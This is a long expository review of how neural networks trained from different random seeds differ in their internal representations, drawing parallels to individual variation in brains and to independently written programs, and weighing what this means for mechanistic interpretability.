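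The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed cases ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, counting an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees. The lowest score was barely above the roughly 0.06 expected from random guessing. Yang and Park set a threshold of 0.205, just above the best score of any model whose pretraining had kept the two groups apart. Only 62 of the 278 runs passed it, and only 15 reached 0.30.

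Neither pretraining loss nor performance on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning identified the runs that did well on the mixed cases. Of the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss, two were among the top 15, about as many as expected by chance. The typical run scored 0.89 on the new examples, but many runs that did well on them failed on the mixed cases. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each first reached the same loss. Scores on the mixed cases still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with the scores after full pretraining, so small differences in loss can't account for the spread.

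The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the choice of pretrained model. Across 43 randomly chosen pretrained models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, that choice accounted for about 74% of the variation in scores. A smaller experiment gave 90%, but that figure is inflated because Yang and Park chose its seven models to cover the full range of scores.

### Is the representation the cause?

Yang and Park propose that each run forms a different representation of the cities during pretraining, and that this representation limits what fine-tuning can achieve. They tested this by changing the representations directly.

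In one experiment, researchers added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations during both pretraining and fine-tuning, and accuracy on mixed cases rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they instead assigned each city the coordinates of another city and kept that assignment fixed, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct geometry and not just from having a fixed label for each city. These scores aren't comparable with those of the 278 runs because the experiment used different pretraining tasks and settings. The experiment also shows only that a correct map is sufficient when researchers supply one, since accuracy fell to chance or below when they removed the coordinates at test time.

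The next experiment is closer to what ordinary models do, because it uses only what another run had learned. Yang and Park took one of the three best runs as a teacher and two poor runs as recipients. They continued each recipient's training on ordinary pretraining text, but with a loss that made its activations in the fifth of six layers match the teacher's:

loss = ‖h₅(x) − h₅ᵗᵉᵃᶜʰᵉʳ(x)‖²

They then fine-tuned the recipients with this loss still on. They also tried copying the teacher's behaviour instead, by training each recipient to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

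| Treatment | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Copying the teacher's behaviour | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying behaviour raised how often the recipients' most likely next token matched the teacher's, from 81% to 83% and 84%. But it didn't help on the mixed cases, even when Yang and Park gave the behaviour loss five times the weight. Two models can therefore behave similarly on the pretraining text and still differ in what they can learn next.

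The comparison isn't completely even. The models already agreed on most of the text, so copying behaviour gave the recipients little new information, while copying a whole layer gave them 128 numbers for every token. Copying a layer also transfers both its axes and its geometry, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference. The recipients needed the teacher throughout. When Yang and Park removed the matching loss before fine-tuning, one recipient rose to 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10.

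A further experiment used models whose pretraining text never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of 30 such runs passed the threshold. Statements about cities within each group leave the relative positions of the two maps poorly determined, which is another case of underspecification. Fine-tuning on the missing relations afterwards didn't correct this, and all 25 runs that received it still failed. Copying the representation of a model with a joint map into one of these runs raised its score from 0.08 to 0.32.

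Poor runs still learn the fine-tuning examples because fine-tuning can reshape their representations to fit. When Yang and Park limited how quickly the fifth layer could change, the models no longer all did well on familiar examples, and their accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. The models that did well on these were more likely to do well on the mixed cases too. In copying with 274 different teachers and one recipient, the recipient's score had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's score under this restriction. In a smaller set of 29 teachers, the recipient's score had no such relationship with the teacher's ordinary fine-tuning score (−0.21). An ordinary fine-tuning score is therefore an imperfect measure of how good a representation is.

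Yang and Park couldn't identify what makes a representation good. Summaries of its geometry, such as how many dimensions it effectively uses, barely predicted the outcome. How well a simple linear readout could extract the correct angle before any fine-tuning was a better predictor, but the top tenth of runs on this measure included only seven of the 15 best.

### Initial weights and data order

The pretraining seed determines both the initial weights and the data order. To separate their effects, Yang and Park combined the initial weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from each of the ten, which gave 100 pretrained models.

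Neither the initial weights nor the data order of a good run gave good scores without the other. The best original run's initial weights averaged 0.15 with the other nine data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other nine sets of initial weights. Across the ten seeds, the original score had little correlation with the average score for the same initial weights (−0.12) or the same data order (0.02). The two best new combinations scored 0.36 and 0.35, each higher than both of the original runs it combined.

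Yang and Park conclude that the outcome depends on the combination of initial weights and data order, unlike in modular addition, where the initial embedding alone makes a network more likely to learn some frequencies. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because each combination had only one pretraining run and, with ten seeds, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The initial weights or the data order alone could still have a moderate effect. A simple reading is that a new combination works like a new seed, since 14 of the 90 new combinations (16%) passed the threshold, compared with 22% of the original 278 runs.

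### The same test in language models

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which each have ten public versions that differ only in seed. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, then fine-tuned the models on which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, the fine-tuning text also included the question of which country the person lived in, with its answer. They tested the models on the same question for the other 160 people. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.05.

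After ordinary fine-tuning, the ten versions scored between 0.21 and 0.32 at the smaller size and between 0.30 and 0.54 at the larger. Yang and Park used only one fine-tuning seed for these comparisons, so some of the spread may come from fine-tuning.

At the smaller size, copying a deep layer from a strong version raised the weakest version's score from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that kept that version close to its original representation gave 0.26. At the larger size, Yang and Park tried two teachers, two recipients and several settings. Copying from layers 20 and 22 (of 24) raised one recipient from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and the other from 0.37 to between 0.48 and 0.55. Behaviour copying again scored close to ordinary fine-tuning.

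The result depends on the settings. Copying an early layer did not help at the smaller size. At the larger size, an earlier attempt with middle layers and a stronger matching loss never beat the control. Yang and Park then switched to deeper layers and a weaker loss. The "strong" versions were those that scored best when their representations could change only slowly. One of the two larger teachers had scored 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range. These results show that useful structure can pass from one seed's model to another's, but they are weaker evidence that the representation explains the original differences between seeds.

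Yang and Park acknowledge that their main causal evidence comes from an artificial world and that they tested only transformers. Copying also recovered only part of what a good representation allows, and reached about 0.28 in the main experiment. They say it is unknown whether the same happens in larger models.

### Evidence that training is stable

The Pythia versions come from *PolyPythias*, whose analysis emphasises stability. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues found that average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across the ten seeds at each model size, and that it improved at similar points in training. They also trained simple classifiers to extract seven kinds of information from the activations, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. The amount the classifiers could extract changed in the same way during training across seeds. This shows that the models carry similar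 information, but they may arrange it differently.

Two of the 50 runs, both 410M models, were exceptions. Their loss spiked during training and their scores dropped sharply. Statistics of their weights began to deviate well before the scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably. If Yang and Park's weak versions include these two runs, part of the spread they found at 410M reflects unstable training rather than the ordinary effect of a seed.

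Similar averages also conceal many different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small get many questions wrong.

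Van der Wal and colleagues measured average performance after pretraining, and Yang and Park measured how the same models generalised after learning something new. The two studies don't contradict each other, because models can perform similarly on average and still generalise differently.

### When scores fall into two clusters

For some abilities, hardly any runs score near the average over seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that mostly succeeded and one of runs that mostly failed.

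This can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%. If a larger model raises the share of successful runs from 30% to 60%, the average score rises from 27% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size could see a large jump or no improvement, depending on the seed. Size still matters. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer models never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide they were.

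Another of their experiments shows two clusters that correspond to different rules. The models learned to turn statements into questions, as in "My unicorn does move" and "Does my unicorn move?" Such examples fit both a rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front. For "The dog that can bark will sleep", the first rule gives "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" and the second gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?"

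The question examples in training fit both rules, although other sentences in the data gave indirect evidence for one or the other. When the data mostly favoured the correct rule, models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that separate the rules, which suggests that they applied neither consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent but did not all follow the same rule, as most scored 100% and some scored 0%.

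Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the knowledge test MMLU. They gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then trained each whole model further, with 80 seeds. When test-style questions made up 10% of the training mix, the smaller model's scores fell into two clusters, one near 0% and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The runs near 0% had failed to relearn the answer format, so the clusters don't reflect a difference in knowledge. The larger model relearned the format with every seed. All the runs at each size began from the same pretrained weights, so they show how further training can diverge, not how independently trained models differ.

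A pass-or-fail score can create clusters artificially, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with measures based on the loss, which can change smoothly. The clusters remained, but the language models' ordinary training losses formed a single smooth peak and did not reveal the split.

In Yang and Park's artificial world, the results across seeds look more like a long tail than two separate groups. Of the runs, 216 were below 0.205, 47 were between 0.205 and 0.30, 12 were between 0.30 and 0.40, and three were higher. A handful of seeds could therefore easily miss the best outcomes.

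### How large are the models?

Researchers need several pretraining runs to study the seed's effect, and the cost of each run rises steeply with model size. *PolyPythias* lists the main earlier collections of such runs. Karamcheti and colleagues released a set of GPT-2 models in 2021, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs in 2022, and Madaan and colleagues trained a set of Llama-2-7B models in 2024.

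| Collection | Parameters | Runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | One size (BERT-base) | 25 | Mostly final models |
| GPT-2 set | 124 million and 355 million | 10 in total | 600 per run |
| *PolyPythias* | Five sizes, 14 million to 410 million | 10 per size | 154 per run |
| Llama-2-7B set | 7 billion | 10 | 21 analysed, none public as of early 2025 |

In the results so far, larger models don't consistently depend less on the seed. The larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one, but fine-tuning results varied more for the larger BERT in Jordan's experiment, and Yang and Park's ten Pythia versions differed more from one another at 410 million parameters than at 160 million. Zhao and colleagues cite the 7-billion-parameter runs as evidence that out-of-distribution performance can vary widely at that size. Without the checkpoints, other researchers can't fine-tune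 those models or copy representations between them to find out why.

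## How much do individual brains and independently written programs vary?

Brains of the same species have a lot in common, and programmers who work separately from the same instructions write different programs. People who compare neural networks to brains often assume that every brain is different, and people who compare them to software often assume that a program has one right design, but neither assumption is quite true.

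### Degeneracy

In biology, degeneracy is the ability of structurally different components to do the same job. Edelman and Gally (2001) argue in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* that it occurs at every level, from genes to whole populations. The genetic code is the standard example, because several three-letter codons can stand for the same amino acid.

Degeneracy means that different parts can do the same job, whereas redundancy in engineering usually means having duplicates. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, compares a boat that has sails and oars with a boat that has two engines. A lack of wind stops the sails but not the oars, whereas bad fuel can stop both engines.

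The term covers both alternative mechanisms within one animal and differences between animals that behave alike. The differences between animals are more like those between neural networks trained from different seeds.

### One rhythm from many settings

Much of the evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In crabs, it has only 26 neurons, according to *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*. Researchers can identify each one by the muscles it connects to, as *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* explains. This lets them compare the same neuron in two animals, which is rarely possible with two artificial networks because the order of their neurons is arbitrary.

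About a third of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, which repeats every second or two. A pacemaker group fires in bursts and inhibits two other types of neuron, called LP and PY. When a burst ends, the inhibited neurons rebound and fire, first LP and then PY.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with one model neuron for the pacemaker group, one for LP and one for PY. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Seven synapses connected the neurons. Four of these had five possible strengths and three had six, ranging from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to almost fix the voltage of the receiving neuron. The number of possible circuits was therefore:

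5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

They simulated all of them and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. The strictest test used 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Each feature had to lie within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons fire in the right order, with the right overlaps and gaps | 4,047,375 | 20% |
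| All 15 features are also in the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The successful circuits varied widely. All 150 combinations of model neurons could pass the strictest test, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with nearly identical rhythms, though every setting they compare differs by at least a factor of three. Most synapses still varied over the full range even among circuits that matched a chosen example's rhythm to within 10% on all 15 features.

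The settings still matter, since about 98% of the circuits failed the strictest test. The synapse from LP to PY was almost always weak in the successful circuits, exceeding 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of them, and it is weak in real animals too. The choice of pacemaker largely determined the speed of the rhythm. The same synapse strengths gave very different rhythms when combined with different neurons, so the effects of the settings depend on one another.

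A more recent modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found similar variety in a set of circuits that all produced the same sequence of bursts with similar timing. Across the set, seven of the 15 parameters each covered more than 94% of the allowed range.

Simulations can show which settings would work, but not which ones animals have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits vary this much. There is direct evidence of at least some variation. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements of electrical currents in the same identified neuron, which differed severalfold in strength between animals. *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, a 2023 article, describes recordings confirming that animals with structural differences have the same rhythm.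 But severalfold variation is much less than the range Prinz and colleagues allowed for synapses, so real animals may use only some of the settings that would work.

### What individual brains share

Much about the pyloric circuit doesn't vary. Researchers worked out its connections in lobsters, and its core is the same in crabs. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports the first recordings of the pyloric rhythm in two more crab species. In one, the Asian shore crab, the rhythm was consistent between animals and the neurons fired in the usual order.

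Prinz and colleagues built this common plan into their simulation by giving every circuit the same possible connections and selecting only LP and PY neurons that rebound after inhibition. Their result therefore shows that one mechanism can work with many settings, but not that different lobsters use different mechanisms. The closest parallel in modular addition is two networks that use the same method with different frequencies.

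The visual cortex of mammals has a similar mix of common structure and individual detail. Starting in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in cats, and later in monkeys, that respond best to edges at a particular orientation. Such neurons are a normal part of the primary visual cortex in both species. This area also contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring points in view activate neighbouring patches of cortex and the centre of gaze takes up a disproportionately large share. Later visual areas contain their own maps in a predictable arrangement, so researchers can locate corresponding areas in different people.

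The finer details vary. In cats and monkeys, neurons that prefer similar orientations sit close together, and the pattern of these groups across the cortex differs in each animal. Someone who had studied one monkey would know what kinds of neuron to expect in another, but not which orientation the neurons at a given spot would prefer.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, measured how similar activity in the visual cortex was across eight people. Each person saw the same 515 photographs several times while their brain activity was recorded with fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. For each person, the researchers identified patterns of activity that recurred when the photographs were repeated. They then used a linear model to predict that person's activity from another person's, and scored how fully the predictions captured each pattern, from 0 to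 1.

The score averaged 0.959 for a person's most reproducible pattern and 0.868 for the top ten. The second score gives more weight to more reproducible patterns, and the first three account for nearly 90% of the weight, so people could differ much more in the other seven without lowering the score much.

This is strong evidence that people share the main patterns of activity in these areas, but not much evidence about individual neurons. Each fMRI measurement combines the activity of many neurons, and the linear model can mix measurements from different places. The result is most like finding matching directions in two artificial networks whose individual neurons may not match.

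### Programs by independent authors

Programs vary because a specification usually defines what a program must do but not how. For example, a list can be sorted in several ways. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and then combines them. Both give the right answer, but for a million items in random order, insertion sort needs about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million.

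Sorting programs can also give different outputs when the specification leaves something out, such as how to order ties. Suppose a list contains Ann (20), Bob (20) and Cat (10), in that order, and the programs sort it by age. Insertion sort gives Cat, Ann, Bob. Selection sort, which repeatedly swaps the smallest remaining item into the next position, first swaps Cat with Ann and gives Cat, Bob, Ann. A test that checks only the ages would pass both programs. Similarly, an ordinary test may fail to distinguish two networks that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

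*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Some engineers had proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. This works best if different versions fail on different inputs. If two versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one input in a million.

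Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence task from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than if they had failed independently.

One reason is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers can go wrong in the same place even when their programs are designed differently. Separately trained networks can also share failures. For example, all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs failed on the same type of sentence.

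Programmers are only partly comparable to random seeds, because they choose their methods for reasons and often learn the same techniques from the same textbooks. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the common ideas that one specification leads to one program and that separate authors make unrelated mistakes.

### Individual differences among vision networks

Neuroscientists often use image classifiers as models of the visual system, usually studying one trained copy of each design. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, asked whether one copy is enough. They trained networks that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights, and compared them using neuroscientists' methods for comparing brains. The networks classified images about equally well, but their representations differed substantially in the middle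 and later layers.

The networks were fairly consistent in how they related categories to one another, such as whether the average cat was closer to the average dog than to the average lorry. They differed mostly in how they arranged individual images within and around those categories. This makes sense because training to classify rewards networks for separating cats from dogs but does little to determine which two cats should be close together. Mehrer and colleagues recommended that neuroscientists base their conclusions on groups of networks.

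Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found a similar pattern in 162 vision models that differed in design, training task and data. They showed each model 22,248 photographs from 1,854 categories of object, measured how similarly it represented each pair of photographs, and summarised those similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more. For example, one dimension might give high scores to animals and another to food.

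To find out which dimensions recur, Mahner and colleagues matched each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model. They scored each dimension by its average agreement with its matches, corrected for chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the same dimension appears in every model.

The average score was about 0.20 and the highest was 0.54. Repeating the summary on a single model gave a typical agreement of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions fell well short of a perfect match. The shared dimensions mostly distinguished object categories, while the model-specific ones mostly varied within categories, much as Mehrer and colleagues found for networks that differed only in random seed.

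People also found the shared dimensions easier to understand. Volunteers looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on a dimension and judged what they had in common. They saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. But model-specific dimensions contributed about as much to a model's overall similarities as shared ones did. Larger or more accurate models didn't share more dimensions, in contrast to the trend that Huh and colleagues reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

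### Shared dimensions and brain recordings

Mahner and colleagues also tested whether the dimensions that models share resemble anything in the brain. They used each model's 50 dimensions to predict recorded activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. The recordings came from two macaque monkeys that had seen photographs from the same collection. The more a model had in common with other models, the better it predicted this activity, with a correlation of 0.74.

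The correlation is across models, between how much a model shares with others and how well it predicts the recordings. It doesn't mean that shared dimensions explain 74% of the brain's activity. Mahner and colleagues included 25 networks trained on narrow visual tasks, such as removing noise from images. These networks shared little with other models, and they would strengthen the correlation if they also predicted brain activity poorly.

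A comparison within each model avoids this problem. Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half, and the more shared half predicted the recordings better. It also better predicted which of three photographs people picked as the odd one out. It predicted 42% of their choices, compared with 37% for the less shared half and 33% for guessing.

As a further control, Mahner and colleagues tested untrained versions of 79 designs:

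| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with other networks of the same kind | 0.196 | 0.223 |
| Average accuracy in predicting brain activity (correlation) | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Correlation between agreement and that accuracy | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Average accuracy in predicting human choices | 43.8% | 35.2% |
| Correlation between agreement and that accuracy | 0.76 | 0.67 |

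Untrained networks agreed with one another about as much as trained ones did, but on different dimensions. How much an untrained network shared with the others was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the monkeys' brain activity. Networks can therefore agree with one another without resembling the brain, and training seems to produce the kind of agreement that makes them resemble it. The results for human choices are less clear. Untrained networks predicted these choices only slightly better than guessing, but those that shared more with other networks still predicted them better, so the relationship between sharing and prediction may come partly from the networks' designs and the photographs.

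Two earlier studies also linked what different neural networks share to human brain activity. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (Hosseini, Casto and colleagues, 2024) found that models matched the brain better on sentences and images that different models represented in similar ways. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that keeping fewer than ten of vision networks' most widely shared dimensions had little effect on their similarity to the visual cortex.

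A model's accuracy at predicting brain activity is an imperfect measure of its similarity to the brain. Nakamura and colleagues found cases in which trained and untrained versions of a network predicted activity in early and intermediate visual areas about equally well but captured different patterns in that activity. Larger models can also have an advantage simply because they provide more numbers, or dimensions, to predict from. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) and concluded that larger and more capable language models tend to match the brain better. But in one of those studies, Lin and colleagues found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed after controlling for the number of dimensions. Mahner and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using 50 dimensions for every model.

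The match between shared dimensions and brains may have other causes. Most of the models learned from photographs that people chose to take, and many learned categories that people defined. The test photographs showed everyday objects, which may favour dimensions that separate familiar categories. Mahner and colleagues found that the relationship remained after they accounted for how strongly each model grouped images by category, so categories alone don't explain it. They didn't retrain any of the models from new seeds, so it isn't known whether the dimensions that match the brain also stay the same when only the seed changes.

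## Does shared or seed-dependent structure decide between the program view and the brain view?

Since brains share structure and programs vary, it isn't obvious that agreement between networks makes them more like programs, or that disagreement makes them more like brains. The reasoning is easier to check when each step has its own line. The argument for treating networks as programs is:

1. Networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits.
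2. What researchers find in one network therefore holds in others.
3. Researchers can therefore compile a finite catalogue of parts and use it to read any network as programmers read code.

The argument for treating them as brains starts from the opposite observation:

1. Each network settles on its own solution.
2. What researchers find in one network therefore doesn't hold in others.
3. Researchers must therefore study networks one at a time, and use statistics to describe groups of them.

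These are simplified versions of the arguments, and the researchers in this debate mostly hold more qualified views. Both arguments start from a claim that is only partly true, since some features recur across seeds and many do not. Even if those claims were entirely true, the later steps wouldn't follow.

### From shared parts to readable code

Living things can share structure just as programs can. Olah and colleagues explained why universality matters by comparing networks with living things. If every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins, biologists might study a few important species instead of cells in general. Olah and colleagues also thought the universality hypothesis would gain extremely strong support if researchers could use artificial networks to predict a feature that biologists then found in brains. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency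 detectors as a candidate. Finding the same feature in networks and brains would not be a good reason to conclude that the two are unlike.

Whether a finding about one network transfers to another depends on what the two networks share. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ when someone intervenes on them. For example, removing a direction that is active for photographs of dogs might stop one image classifier from recognising dogs but have no effect on another that does not use the direction. A prediction based on the first network about the effect of removing the direction would then be wrong for the second, even though the label "dog direction" fits both.

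A list of features also isn't enough to understand a network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described much of the activity of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in terms of 30 million features, but still had to find out how those features interact. At one minute per feature, labelling them all by hand would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Connections add to the work. Olah and colleagues note that one connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections.

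### From individual solutions to case studies

Researchers have reverse-engineered networks that learn modular addition, even though the frequencies these networks use vary by seed, so a solution can differ between networks and still be understood.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that interpreting a single network isn't enough to understand others. But if their account of networks that combine shuffles is right, they have something close to a periodic table for that task, and a researcher who examines a new network only has to find out which irreducible representations it uses. Chughtai and colleagues also wrote that if universality turned out to be false, small models might still teach some general principles, but researchers should shift their effort to automated methods that can interpret large models directly. That shift would change how researchers reverse-engineer networks without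 weakening the case for doing so.

Zhong and colleagues responded to the variety of learned algorithms by proposing a different goal for researchers, which is to map the "algorithmic phase space", or which algorithms a network can learn and which training settings lead to each. A phase diagram for water similarly shows which temperatures and pressures produce ice, liquid or steam. Making such a map requires many training runs and statistics, as the brain view recommends, and a step-by-step account of each algorithm, as the program view recommends.

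Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues worry more about variety. They argue that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one task, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for the same task, and finding them all could be impractical. Their evidence that the Clock and Pizza networks are alike is meant to remove an apparent counterexample to universality. They claim only that this makes universality possible again.

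Something like the situation they fear does occur in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", one path goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while another goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found several such paths at work on almost every prompt they studied. Having several mechanisms for one task makes a network harder, but not impossible, to analyse. Lindsey and colleagues could still test the longer path by suppressing the features for Texas and activating those for California, which made the model answer "Sacramento".

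Studying systems one at a time isn't specific to brains either. An engineer trying to work out what a program does without its source code also studies that particular program. We can learn how one network works without statistics on others, but we need those statistics to find out how often a training procedure produces networks that fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Transfer and short description are separate questions

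Both arguments treat two questions as one. One is whether a finding about one network also holds in another. The other is whether the network, or the part of it under study, has a short and faithful description. Here "short" means that a person can use the description, and "faithful" means that it correctly predicts what the network does, including after someone changes one of its parts. All four combinations of answers occur:

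| | Researchers have a short, faithful description | Researchers have no such description |
|---|---|---|
| **The finding transfers** | Induction heads in language models | Which texts lie close together in Pythia-410M |
| **The finding doesn't transfer** | The frequencies in one modular-addition network | Most single neurons in GPT2-medium |

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, support the program view because they appear in many models and can be described in one sentence.

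The main network of Nanda and colleagues can be described by five frequencies and a formula for the scores, which is much shorter than a list of the 131,072 weights in its layer of neurons alone. The same five frequencies would give wrong predictions for another trained network, but only those numbers would need to be replaced.

The pairs of Pythia-410M models that Shi and colleagues compared are the reverse case. Models from different seeds largely agree on which inputs are neighbours, but nobody has a short rule for identifying those neighbours. Similarly, two good bilingual dictionaries agree on most words, but neither can be reduced to a page.

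Most neurons in GPT2-medium have no close match in other models, and many respond to unrelated properties, so they take longer to describe. A better unit than the neuron could have a shorter description, transfer to other models more often, or both.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends reverse engineering without relying on transfer. In it, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. Their definition requires explanations to be causal and open to refutation, but it doesn't require a second network to have the same solution.

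### An objection that doesn't depend on the seed

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott reject reverse engineering because modern models are so large and complex. Their argument does not rely on differences between seeds and would be just as strong if every training run produced the same network.

Their central argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If such an explanation worked, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A summary also tends to leave out rare cases, where safety problems often arise.

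This is a good argument against a short description of a whole language model. Modular addition fits it well, because there a simple formula can replace the network. But the argument has less force against explanations of single behaviours. An operating system has no faithful one-paragraph summary either, yet programmers can find out why it crashed, because other programmers divided it into parts and most of those parts have nothing to do with the crash. Nobody divided up a language model in this way. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* explains that such models learn their own strategies in training instead of being programmed directly. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether training also produces parts they can study separately.

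Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the record of interpretability research, whose returns they call "roughly nonexistent". DeepMind researchers spent months finding components of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to carry out one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor and change a model's behaviour. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests to them that single components explain little.

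Two months earlier, Lindsey and colleagues had argued for starting from small parts, because researchers can often test a hypothesis with simple tools but usually find it harder to think of the right one. For example, they had expected the model to write rhyming couplets by looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word of a line. Instead, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active before the line began, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. A researcher who tested only the expected explanation could have missed this. They also call simpler, top-down methods complementary to their own.

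Their results support parts of both positions. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their case studies as "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in this one model. The published examples are the successes, but they still show some progress. They also found that a faithful account of the model seems to need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict.

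### Can a network be a program that nobody can read?

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have the same output but very different internal organisation. Each network draws one image by taking a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. Because there are so few inputs, researchers can display each neuron's activity as a picture.

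One of these networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from a set of 15, while an algorithm randomly changed the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained a network of the same design, starting from new random weights, to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the usual training method, and the two images look identical.

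The networks have little in common internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through the later ones, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular for 12 layers and the picture becomes symmetrical only at the output. Changing a weight distorts the image in ways that have no clear meaning.

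Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts do the same job, and entangled because changing one thing also changes unrelated things. They compare it to spaghetti code full of copied and pasted logic, and the Picbreeder network to clean, modular software. Both networks are programs in this comparison, so calling a network a program doesn't settle whether anyone can read it.

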